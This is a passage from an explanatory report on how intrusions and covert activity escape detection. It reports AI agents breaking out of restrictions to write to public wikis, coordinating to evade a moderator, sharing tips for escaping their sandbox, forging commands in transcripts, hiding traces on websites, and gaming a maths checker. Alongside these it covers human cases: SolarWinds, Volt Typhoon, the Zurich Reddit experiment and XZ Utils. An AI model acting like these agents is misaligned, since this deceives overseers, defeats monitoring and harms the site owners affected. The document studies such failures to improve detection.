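The investigators needed three visits to get most of this evidence. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and then had about 285, which turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators discovered the falsified commands only after OpenAI supplied the nearly complete set for the third visit. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the public might still believe that the transcripts were reliable.

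The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, because a single one often ran to many millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have. Hugging Face used another company's model, which avoided relying on one that had taken part in the attack, but it too depended on an AI to read its logs.

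OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but before July it used them mainly on internal coding work and much less on research runs like these. It has since extended them, and says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and it concerns agents that wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, though they might well have thought they had one.

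## Human intrusions that stayed hidden: SolarWinds and Volt Typhoon

Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents in under three days, but the agents had taken thousands of actions over a weekend and made little effort to hide from people. Hackers who work for governments can be far more patient. One group spent almost two years inside the network of SolarWinds, an American software company, before the company found out. Another, which US agencies call Volt Typhoon, kept its access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

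### An update with a backdoor

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In early 2020 intruders added a backdoor (code that lets an outsider in) to Orion's official updates. Customers then installed the backdoor themselves by following the standard security advice to keep software up to date.

According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders altered the automated process that turns the company's source code into a finished program. They did not change the source code itself, so a programmer who reread it would have found nothing wrong.

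| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders get into SolarWinds' network |
| October 2019 | They test their method by adding harmless code to Orion |
| 20 February 2020 | They start adding the backdoor |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the altered updates |
| June 2020 | The intruders remove their code from SolarWinds' systems |
| Late November 2020 | The security firm FireEye finds an intruder in its own network |
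| 12 December 2020 | FireEye tells SolarWinds about the backdoor |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye tells the public |

In January 2021 SolarWinds said the earliest suspicious activity it had found was in September 2019. By May its chief executive had put the start at January 2019, according to a timeline by ChannelE2E. Four more months of investigation had lengthened the known lag before discovery from about 15 months to about 23. The true lag may be longer, because SolarWinds could not establish exactly when or how the intruders first got in.

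About 33,000 customers used Orion, and Krebs on Security (2020) reports that fewer than 18,000 of them may have installed an affected version. SolarWinds based that figure on downloads, but some customers never installed the software they downloaded, and others put it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact its makers. Nobody has published an exact count of installations.

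SolarWinds estimates that the intruders went on to hack fewer than 100 of these customers, or at most about one in 180. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* gives a slightly higher total of nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. The figures may be compatible, because the campaign also had victims that did not use SolarWinds' products.

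This restraint probably helped the intruders, since each further break-in would have given another security team something to notice. The chances of discovery across the 18,000 downloads were far from independent, because every customer had the same code from the same trusted supplier and so had the same reason not to examine it.

### The second phone

FireEye investigates break-ins for other companies. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, Mandia (2021) told Congress how his staff found the intruder. In late November 2020, they received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, and the alert had the lowest severity rating, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. FireEye's staff asked the employee anyway. He had not registered a phone, so somebody else was logging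 in as him.

The log entry was accurate and looked harmless. Staff learned what it meant by asking the one person who knew. Bank employees also asked Archegos directly about its GSX shares, but the people there had a reason to lie.

FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. When it announced the break-in on 8 December, it still didn't know how the intruder had entered. Investigators had run out of other leads, and their earliest trace of the intruder was on a server running SolarWinds software. They took the software apart and found the backdoor two or three weeks after the alert.

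By then the intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months, though they were seldom active. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* quotes Mandia as saying they might spend three hours there one day and then stay away for a week.

Few victims could have done what FireEye did. Mandia told Congress that the others learned of the break-in only when the police or a business partner told them. Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, said at the committee's *Open Hearing* (2021) that neither the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort nor anyone else had detected the campaign before FireEye. He asked whether everyone would still be unaware of it if FireEye had missed it or kept quiet. Nobody can know, but the discovery depended on FireEye following up an alert it could easily have ignored.

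FireEye could attribute the intrusion partly because it had kept detailed records of the traces in its cases going back 17 years. It concluded that the intruders worked for a foreign intelligence service, and later that the service was Russian. Such records are most useful against someone who has been careless before, so they would help less with an AI that had not previously acted on its own.

### Five years in infrastructure networks

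The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks against hackers, issued the advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* on 7 February 2024 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and several partners. The American agencies believe that the hacking group Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state and wants to be able to disrupt US infrastructure in a crisis or war. They found it in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations.

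In some of these networks, the agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years, since early 2019 or before. They first warned the public about Volt Typhoon in May 2023, more than four years after the oldest intrusions began. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which led a joint guide to logging that CISA (2024) announced in August 2024, says that the group has targeted infrastructure since mid-2021. The dates may differ because the main campaign began in mid-2021, while the oldest foothold that investigators have found dates from early 2019 or before.

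Once Volt Typhoon has working accounts, it does little except look around and make sure it can still get in. In one network, it probably copied the database of account names and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. In another, at a water utility, it moved between several servers over nine months and reached one that may have given it access to the systems for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

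An AI that broke into servers to run copies of itself would find it harder to stay this well hidden, because the owner's computing bill would rise. But an AI that only wanted access for later use could leave the servers alone, as Volt Typhoon does.

### Why ordinary tools look like administration

Volt Typhoon rarely installs malicious software after breaking in. It logs in with stolen passwords and uses programs already on the computers, a practice security specialists call living off the land. Many security products look for known malicious files, which these intrusions may not leave behind.

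An intruder with an administrator's password can connect to a server remotely, check who has an account and copy a database, using the same programs the administrator would use to make a backup. Either way, the log shows that the administrator's account connected and which programs ran. When an intruder is responsible, the log records real activity under the wrong person's name, as the payroll entries for Chapman's workers did.

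To tell an intruder's actions from an administrator's, security staff have to know what is normal on that network, such as whether this administrator usually copies this database. CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land Techniques* (2024) explains that many organisations have no record of normal activity to compare with. Security staff often work separately from the administrators who know what is normal. Routine maintenance programs also do many things that look suspicious, and the alerts they set off can hide the few that matter.

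CISA employs teams that test government and private networks by breaking into them, with permission in the case of private ones. These teams often live off the land, using tools already on the network, and defenders rarely detect them. CISA knows about all of its own break-ins, so its evidence includes the undetected ones that are missing from statistics on real intrusions. However, CISA doesn't give a detection rate, and its testers may be more skilled than most criminals.

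Intruders who use this method can still be detected. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that Volt Typhoon's behaviour would be unusual compared with everyday activity, and that defenders could write rules to catch it. For example, an account might start using a server it had never used before. Such activity can have an innocent explanation, so a person has to check it.

### The FBI calls a small utility

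One of Volt Typhoon's victims was Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which supplies two towns about 30 miles from Boston. The Record reports that the FBI called the utility's assistant general manager, David Ketchen, one Friday afternoon about a suspected break-in. FBI agents and CISA staff arrived the following Monday.

Investigators traced the intrusion back to February 2023. SC Media's *US electric utility subjected to almost year-long Volt Typhoon compromise* places the discovery shortly before Thanksgiving that year, which makes the lag nine or ten months. (SC Media also gives a figure of more than 300 days, which fits these dates only if it includes some time after the discovery.)

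Dragos, an industrial security firm that helped the utility, found that the intruders had moved between computers and come close to the equipment that controls its physical operations. They took data, but no sensitive customer information. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, divisions within the network kept the intruders out of the control systems. Those divisions can't have been complete, because one of the earlier problems Dragos lists is that office and control traffic shared a network. Dragos sells monitoring systems and published its account partly to promote them, but it is frank about how little the utility's small staff could see before they had such a system.

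Mandia argued that victims of most crimes are the first to know, whereas only a few government agencies and security firms are in a position to learn of a cyberattack first. The Littleton utility is a good example, since it had the evidence on its own network for months before the FBI alerted it.

### Four ways that logs fail

Sometimes the relevant log never existed, because computers' default settings often record too little to distinguish an intruder from an administrator, and some suppliers charge extra for more detailed logs. Network equipment is a particular problem. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that devices such as routers have little storage and cannot run the usual security tools, so investigators may find almost nothing on them.

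Other logs expire, and many systems overwrite the oldest entries when they run out of space. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that default retention periods are often too short, since an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. Mandiant, the incident-response firm that Mandia founded and Google now owns, describes 90-day retention as standard in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Mandiant also investigated intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies have hidden on network equipment, and found that they had lasted an average of 393 days.

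The next table shows how much of each intrusion would still be in the logs on the day of discovery if the victim kept logs for 90 days. The figures are calculated from that assumption, and the victims' actual retention periods may have been different.

| Intrusion | Time before discovery | Share covered by 90 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Littleton | 9 to 10 months | About a third |
| BRICKSTORM, average | 393 days | 23% |
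| SolarWinds' own network | About 23 months | 13% |
| Volt Typhoon, longest known | At least 5 years | 5% or less |

The missing evidence covers the start of the intrusion. A victim who cannot find the entry point may fail to close it, and a victim who cannot tell what was taken may have to assume the worst. SolarWinds had some older logs and searched terabytes of data, but it never determined how the intruders got in. It also found that they had moved files that probably contained source code, but it could not confirm what was in them.

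Intruders can also delete logs, and CISA has seen Volt Typhoon clear selected ones to hide its activity. This carries some risk of detection, because Windows makes an entry when someone clears its security log, and CISA advises organisations to investigate every such entry. Some evidence may also survive, because Windows keeps certain application logs for longer than its security logs, and those can show that somebody copied the database of accounts. Falsified records are another danger. OpenAI's agents, for example, forged commands in some of their transcripts.

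A log can also survive intact without anyone comparing it with other evidence. This nearly happened with FireEye's phone alert, which revealed an intruder only when someone compared it with what the employee said. CISA has found that in large organisations, investigating abnormal behaviour may take several months because security and IT staff don't work together, and that intruders extend their access in the meantime.

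### Copies that the intruder cannot reach

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommend sending copies of logs to a separate central store. CISA advises using one where computers can add entries but nobody can change them. The copies a server has already sent will then survive if an intruder wipes the server's own log or the server runs out of space. Mandiant suggests setting the store to raise an alert if a computer unexpectedly stops sending logs, which may expose an intruder who turns off logging.

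A central store also makes it much easier to compare logs from different computers. If one account logs in from two distant cities within an hour, the two computers' logs may each look normal, but together they show that something is wrong. However, the store is an obvious target for intruders, and it can only keep what the computers recorded. If an intruder used an administrator's account, the protected copy will still show the administrator's name.

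Outsiders hold some of the most durable copies of the evidence. Before contacting a website, a computer looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS), and the companies that handle these lookups may keep records of them. The backdoor in Orion made such lookups to reach its controllers. SolarWinds used a sample of DNS data to estimate how many customers had been hacked. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used its own DNS logs to work out when organisations had installed the altered update.

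The intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, but they couldn't recall the Orion updates that customers had already downloaded. FireEye found the backdoor in its copy almost six months later.

This supports the argument from counterparties, but only on whether evidence is preserved. The DNS records had been accumulating for months, but these two analyses came after FireEye had discovered the backdoor. The records show which computers made contact and when, but not what the intruders read or copied.

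### What a median of 14 days leaves out

Mandiant, which publishes the best-known figures on dwell time, reported a median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. In half of these cases, then, the victim found the intrusion, or learned of it from the attacker or someone else, within two weeks.

| How the victim found out | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
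|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party, such as the police or a security firm | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The share of victims who found the intrusion themselves rose from 43% to 52% in a year, while the share who heard from an outside party fell from 43% to 34%. Counting those who heard from the attackers, nearly half of victims still learned of the break-in from someone else.

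The last column helps explain why the median is so short. Ransomware attackers typically lock up a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves to get paid. A short dwell time in these cases is little evidence of how good the defenders are. Spies and North Korean IT workers try to keep their access, and Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 122 days for each group.

A median also doesn't reflect how long the longest cases last. Suppose there are 100 intrusions. In 80 of them, criminals demand a ransom after five days. Spies carry out the other 20, and investigators find 10 of these after 400 days and never find the rest. The median of the 90 known cases is five days, and it would still be five days if the 10 discovered spy intrusions had lasted ten years. The 10 undiscovered intrusions are left out of the calculation.

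The 122-day figure for espionage is a better guide to how long a quiet intruder can expect to stay hidden, and Volt Typhoon's five years seems exceptional even among spies by comparison. But this figure too covers only discovered intrusions, and it may rise when defenders improve, because finding old intrusions adds long dwell times to the data. Mandiant links the latest rise in the overall median to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. There could have been more of these intrusions, or victims could have caught more of them.

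Expired logs can also make intrusions look shorter than they were. Investigators count from the earliest evidence they can find, as SolarWinds did when it first dated its intrusion to September 2019. If a victim's logs go back only 90 days, a two-year intrusion may appear in the statistics as one of 90 days or less.

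## AI posts in public forums that went unrecognised: the Reddit experiment and the German wiki

Few people could have noticed Volt Typhoon, because usually only a network's owner can read its logs. But AI posts can go unrecognised for months even in a public forum, which anyone can read. Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members for about four months, and the moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents posted thousands of messages on a German wiki, and the public heard nothing about it until September.

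The Zurich accounts were trying to change people's minds. The agents on the wiki were coordinating with one another to do better on a task, not trying to persuade anyone, so their case is evidence about whether anybody reads public text.

### Invented people on r/changemyview

Reddit hosts many forums, most of them run by volunteers. On r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member who changes their mind can award the commenter a mark called a delta and explain what persuaded them. The forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments.

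The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison (2025) in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Zurich team used AI to write replies and posted them from dozens of accounts to measure whether they changed people's minds. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports a total of more than 1,700 comments, or about 14 a day. The researchers reviewed the replies before posting them, which probably helped the accounts pass as human, because a reviewer could remove any slip that would have shown a reply was written by AI.

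Some of the accounts had invented life stories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Such a background gives an argument extra weight, and other members can hardly check it because most people on Reddit use pseudonyms and asking a survivor of assault for proof would be cruel.

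The researchers emailed the moderators. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the researchers as apologising for breaking the forum's rules but arguing that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators told their members on Saturday 26 April 2025, more than five months after the experiment began. That interval depended on when the researchers chose to come forward, and a team that kept quiet might have gone on for much longer.

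Reddit said that it had not known about the experiment either. Some readers or automatic filters may still have suspected individual accounts, since forums routinely remove doubtful accounts without finding out who runs them. But removing one account leaves the rest in place. To uncover the experiment, somebody would have had to recognise that dozens of accounts belonged together.

### The objections

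The main ethical objection was that the forum's members had never agreed to take part. Anyone who argued with the supposed assault survivor had reason to think they were talking to a real one. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The company also considered legal action against the researchers.

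The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. It later said it was investigating how the team had conducted the research and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

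The researchers' defence is partly reasonable, because researchers cannot easily warn people about AI comments and then test whether they notice them. But the team could have asked the moderators first. The moderators would probably have refused, but they had the right to decide. Because the results were withdrawn, the experiment is much stronger evidence that AI accounts can go unnoticed than that they can change minds.

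### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Better evidence about persuasion comes from studies whose participants had consented. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

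| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

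The AI's lead over human debaters in persuading people disappeared when the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as theirs. Normally the AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the length and speed limits. The number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

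An instant 300-word reply is an obvious sign of a machine, and participants rated the slowed AI as more human-like. An AI posing as a person in a live chat would therefore have to slow down and lose much of its advantage, although it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion. It would not have to slow down on a forum like r/changemyview, because people there often write long comments and nobody knows how long they took.

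When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. To keep supporters, an AI would probably have to continue talking to them, and each conversation would leave more messages.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would give money after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who spoke to a canvasser gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who spoke to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. These were small sums that participants had only just received, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with their savings. Neither the AI nor the canvassers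 had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### What persuasion leaves behind

If an AI raised money for itself through donations, the donors' banks would have records of the amounts, the dates and the recipient's name. But each payment would look normal, because a real customer had chosen to send their own money. FireEye's employee could say that the second phone wasn't his, but a persuaded donor whose bank asked about a payment would truthfully confirm making it.

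Persuasion that changes only an opinion leaves no payment to trace. The evidence is limited to the messages, the accounts that sent them, the platform's login records and the people who took part. None of these shows why somebody changed their mind. The closest is the explanation a member gives when awarding a delta on r/changemyview, but it is self-reported, and a member who believed an invented life story would not know to mention that it was false.

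People are not very reliable judges of how they were persuaded. When Hackenburg's team asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, the answers had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation). In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

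The researchers could measure the AI's influence because they had a record of people's prior opinions and a control group. Someone investigating a real campaign would usually have neither, and might recover every message without knowing whether they made any difference.

Recognising an AI may not protect people from being persuaded by it either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

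### Messages on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German website for programmers that its readers can edit. It was largely dormant when agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and three other researchers later reconstructed what happened. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) and *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) both describe their report.

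The agents' task involved looking things up online, apparently under time pressure. OpenAI had meant them only to read websites, but they found a way to write to the wiki. They asked each other for answers, shared results and passed on tips for getting round their restrictions.

Activity was modest until 16 June, when the agents started a week of about 13,000 edits. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst on a different subject at the start of July. In total, they left about 18,000 posts under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The agents made up the names, so nobody can tell from them how many agents there were.

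### Who read the posts

| Reader | When | Time since 24 May | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wiki's moderator | 2 June | 9 days | Deleted the posts as spam |
| OpenAI staff, judging by visits to the site | About 21 June | About 4 weeks | Probably stopped the agents |
| Von Arx and her colleagues | Late August | About 3 months | Investigated, then published on 4 September |

The posts on the neglected wiki were a sign that an AI company's agents were writing where the company had forbidden them to write. The moderator quickly noticed that something was wrong. Deleting the posts was sensible, because they looked like spam and small websites receive a lot of it, but it did not bring the agents' behaviour to anyone's attention.

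On 19 June the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They began making backup copies with names starting "ZZZ", so that these would be deleted last. One agent posted a message on the wiki telling the others where to look if a page vanished, and the moderator could have read it. The agents also used the public wiki to discuss how to avoid detection, so they were persistent but not very stealthy.

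Outsiders infer OpenAI's role from the wiki's records. Someone visited the wiki from addresses linked to the company in June, and the agents' activity collapsed about a day later. The researchers concluded that staff had found the posts and shut the agents down. OpenAI employees returned to the site repeatedly, which makes it less likely that the agents' task just happened to end then. If the researchers are right, OpenAI took about four weeks to discover the posts and then said nothing publicly about them for almost eleven more weeks.

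Von Arx and her colleagues found the wiki through a deliberate search for AI agents on the internet, which they began after the July intrusion into Hugging Face. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to, and its list included early wikis. The posts had been public for three months, but they meant something only to people who already suspected such messages existed.

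Messages addressed to people can go unread as well. Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. The trick spread, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to "solve" the other 34. About a quarter of the agents objected, and several reported the flaw through a feedback channel, but nobody was monitoring it at the time. In the attack on Hugging Face, hardly any agents thought of alerting a human. The DeepMind agents had a channel for reporting problems, which may partly explain the difference.

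### Linking the posts to OpenAI

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters, describes several kinds of evidence the researchers had about who was behind the posts. The messages appeared faster than people could write them and focused on the sort of technical questions that AI companies use in tests. This suggested that the posts came from agents in training or under evaluation, but did not identify a particular company.

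About half of the agents used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Names are weak evidence because anyone can type one, though a hoaxer would have needed an odd motive to invent so many on a wiki that almost nobody read. Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses that service, but so do many other customers. The visits by OpenAI's employees were stronger evidence, since the company had little reason to keep checking on a stranger's agents.

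On 5 September, the day after the report came out, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, referring to an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI could confirm this much more easily than outsiders could prove it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* gives the full statement.

The researchers also think the agents ran on a different model from the one that broke into Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). If so, more than one model set up message boards.

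### What OpenAI accepted and what it disputed

OpenAI accepted that its agents had written to the sites. The researchers also found efforts to tamper with the wiki itself, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London considered a hacking attempt. OpenAI disagreed with that description and said the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The more serious dispute is over OpenAI's silence. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that some investigators who wanted to look more closely at such activity had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said it had regarded the wiki incident as similar to examples of misalignment it had already published, and promised a framework for deciding when to disclose such cases. OpenAI did not immediately reply when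 Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited (The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026).

The visits in June imply that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki more than two months before the report appeared, while Reuters's sources spoke only of weeks. Both may be right if the employees who found the wiki did not tell senior staff straight away. News of the message board on OpenAI's own server had also been slow to reach the leaders who handle incidents.

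A regulator may also have known before the public did. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The European Union's AI Act gives companies with the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

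OpenAI could reasonably argue that spam on a dormant wiki did little harm, but the incident was valuable as a warning. If OpenAI had disclosed it when the posts stopped on 22 June, other companies would have learned almost three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI's agents were getting round their restrictions and organising themselves. Those companies might still not have acted on the warning.

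### The search for other sites

After the report came out, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He was sharing new sites within a few hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. A volunteer group he belongs to said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a few posts, and nobody has independently confirmed many of the finds or connected most of the sites to a company.

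Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made nearly 30 edits between May and July to a wiki that a high-school teacher had built for a chemistry class. The agents left links there to help each other. In another case, agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The university's public statistics page recorded these requests, which contained the agents' queries about crime data and somebody's access key.

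The first wiki took three months to find. The next sites took hours, because by then people knew which names and phrases to search for. Such searches find agents that behave like the ones already caught, but would miss an AI that chose ordinary names and wrote something different each time.

Some website owners checked their own records, including the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. In October, it published its results in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found edits that it believes OpenAI's agents made, nearly all of them tests in practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, possibly so that agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The Foundation found no sign that agents had coordinated on its websites or broken into its systems.

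Agents had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the Foundation's services in May. The outage must have been noticeable, but the Foundation reported the possible connection with OpenAI about five months later. Even with security teams and many volunteer editors, it described the activity as difficult to investigate and attribute. The owner of a small website would have little chance of tracing such activity.

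Elsewhere, the evidence may be gone. The digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security reported in October that OpenAI's agents had collected data from 55 websites, including those of US government agencies. The agents had used temporary email addresses and private accounts on a website-scanning service, then deleted records or made them inaccessible. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* adds that the firm couldn't establish whether the agents were covering their tracks or working within the constraints of a test. OpenAI said most of the activity involved routine research tasks.

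### How people find influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Platforms look for signs that supposedly separate accounts are working together, such as shared devices or login addresses, reused text and synchronised posts. Outsiders can look for some of these signs too, as Wiedermann-Möller did by searching for repeated names and phrases, but platforms can go further because they also have private login records.

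Outsiders can sometimes expose an operation by checking what it claims about itself. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes how this happened to the news site Acutus. (A super PAC is an American group that raises and spends money to influence elections.) Someone who received an interview request from a reporter called Michael Chen found no record that he worked there. A detection tool classified the email as AI-generated, and the site's code contained a system for automated written interviews. The site's articles had been shared on X only four times, and about half of that engagement came from the president of one public relations firm. An investigator traced a connection between Acutus and OpenAI's political operation.

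AI-detection tools make mistakes, so the flagged email would have proved little on its own. The missing reporter was a better clue, because real journalists usually have published work and colleagues who know them. People on a pseudonymous forum don't expect a stranger to have either, so the Zurich accounts had an advantage over Acutus. Reddit's login records might have connected those accounts, but someone would first have needed a reason to compare them.

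Smaller operations are also harder to find this way. Changing public opinion takes many accounts or conversations, which leaves many chances to spot a pattern. An AI that wanted something more specific, such as control of software maintained by one tired volunteer, might need to persuade only that person.

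## Invented identities used on software maintainers: XZ Utils and a UK government test

In 2022 one tired volunteer, the Finnish programmer Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression programs that a great many computers relied on. Most versions of the Linux operating system include it. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining his trust, took over much of the work, and added a backdoor in February 2024. In July 2026 an AI agent in a British government test spent less than two days trying to get malicious code into a much smaller program, using false identities to pressure its maintainer.

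Both programs are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes, but only a maintainer can accept a change into the program. An outsider who wants to add harmful code therefore has to break into a maintainer's account, deceive a maintainer or become one.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Much of the XZ story took place on the project's public mailing list, and the programmer Russ Cox published a timeline of the messages days after the discovery. Jia Tan first wrote to the list on 29 October 2021, offering a trivial file of text editor settings. Other small, useful changes followed.

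In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained a related program. Collin apologised for the delays and said Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in future. Kumar wrote in June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested Collin hand the project over. By the end of June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

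Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and produced an official release for the first time in March 2023. Most of the next year's work was ordinary maintenance. But in July 2023, Jia Tan got a Google service that tests open-source programs for bugs to switch off one feature when it tested XZ. The backdoor later relied on that feature.

### A login that took half a second too long

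Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden the harmful code in what looked like damaged compressed files, which a compression program legitimately needs for testing. The instructions for extracting it were only in the package that Linux distributors download, so a programmer reading the public source code would not have found them. Distributors such as Debian and Red Hat assemble thousands of separate programs into a working system, and some distributors' systems connect XZ indirectly to the program that handles remote logins. On those systems, whoever held a secret key could have run commands without an account.

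In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring its performance on a test version of Debian when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processor time. Logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool a few weeks earlier, and traced both problems to XZ. He reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and warned the public the next day. It had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

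The detection lag depends on which action counts as the first. Freund's discovery came 29 months after Jia Tan's first message and about 23 months after Kumar's first complaint, but less than five weeks after the first release with the backdoor. The program contained no backdoor before that release, so inspecting it earlier could not have found one.

### What the mailing list showed

In June 2022 a reader of the mailing list would have seen an overworked maintainer, two impatient users and a helpful newcomer. Many open-source projects have all three. Jia Tan's changes were useful, and the project really was short of people, so Kumar and Ens did not need to invent a problem.

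With hindsight, the two complainers were pushing for what Jia Tan needed. Neither had an obvious presence elsewhere online, and both stopped writing once Collin had promised Jia Tan a larger role. But many real users write to a mailing list only when they want to complain, so these would have been weak clues at the time. Even now, the messages do not prove that one person or group ran all three accounts.

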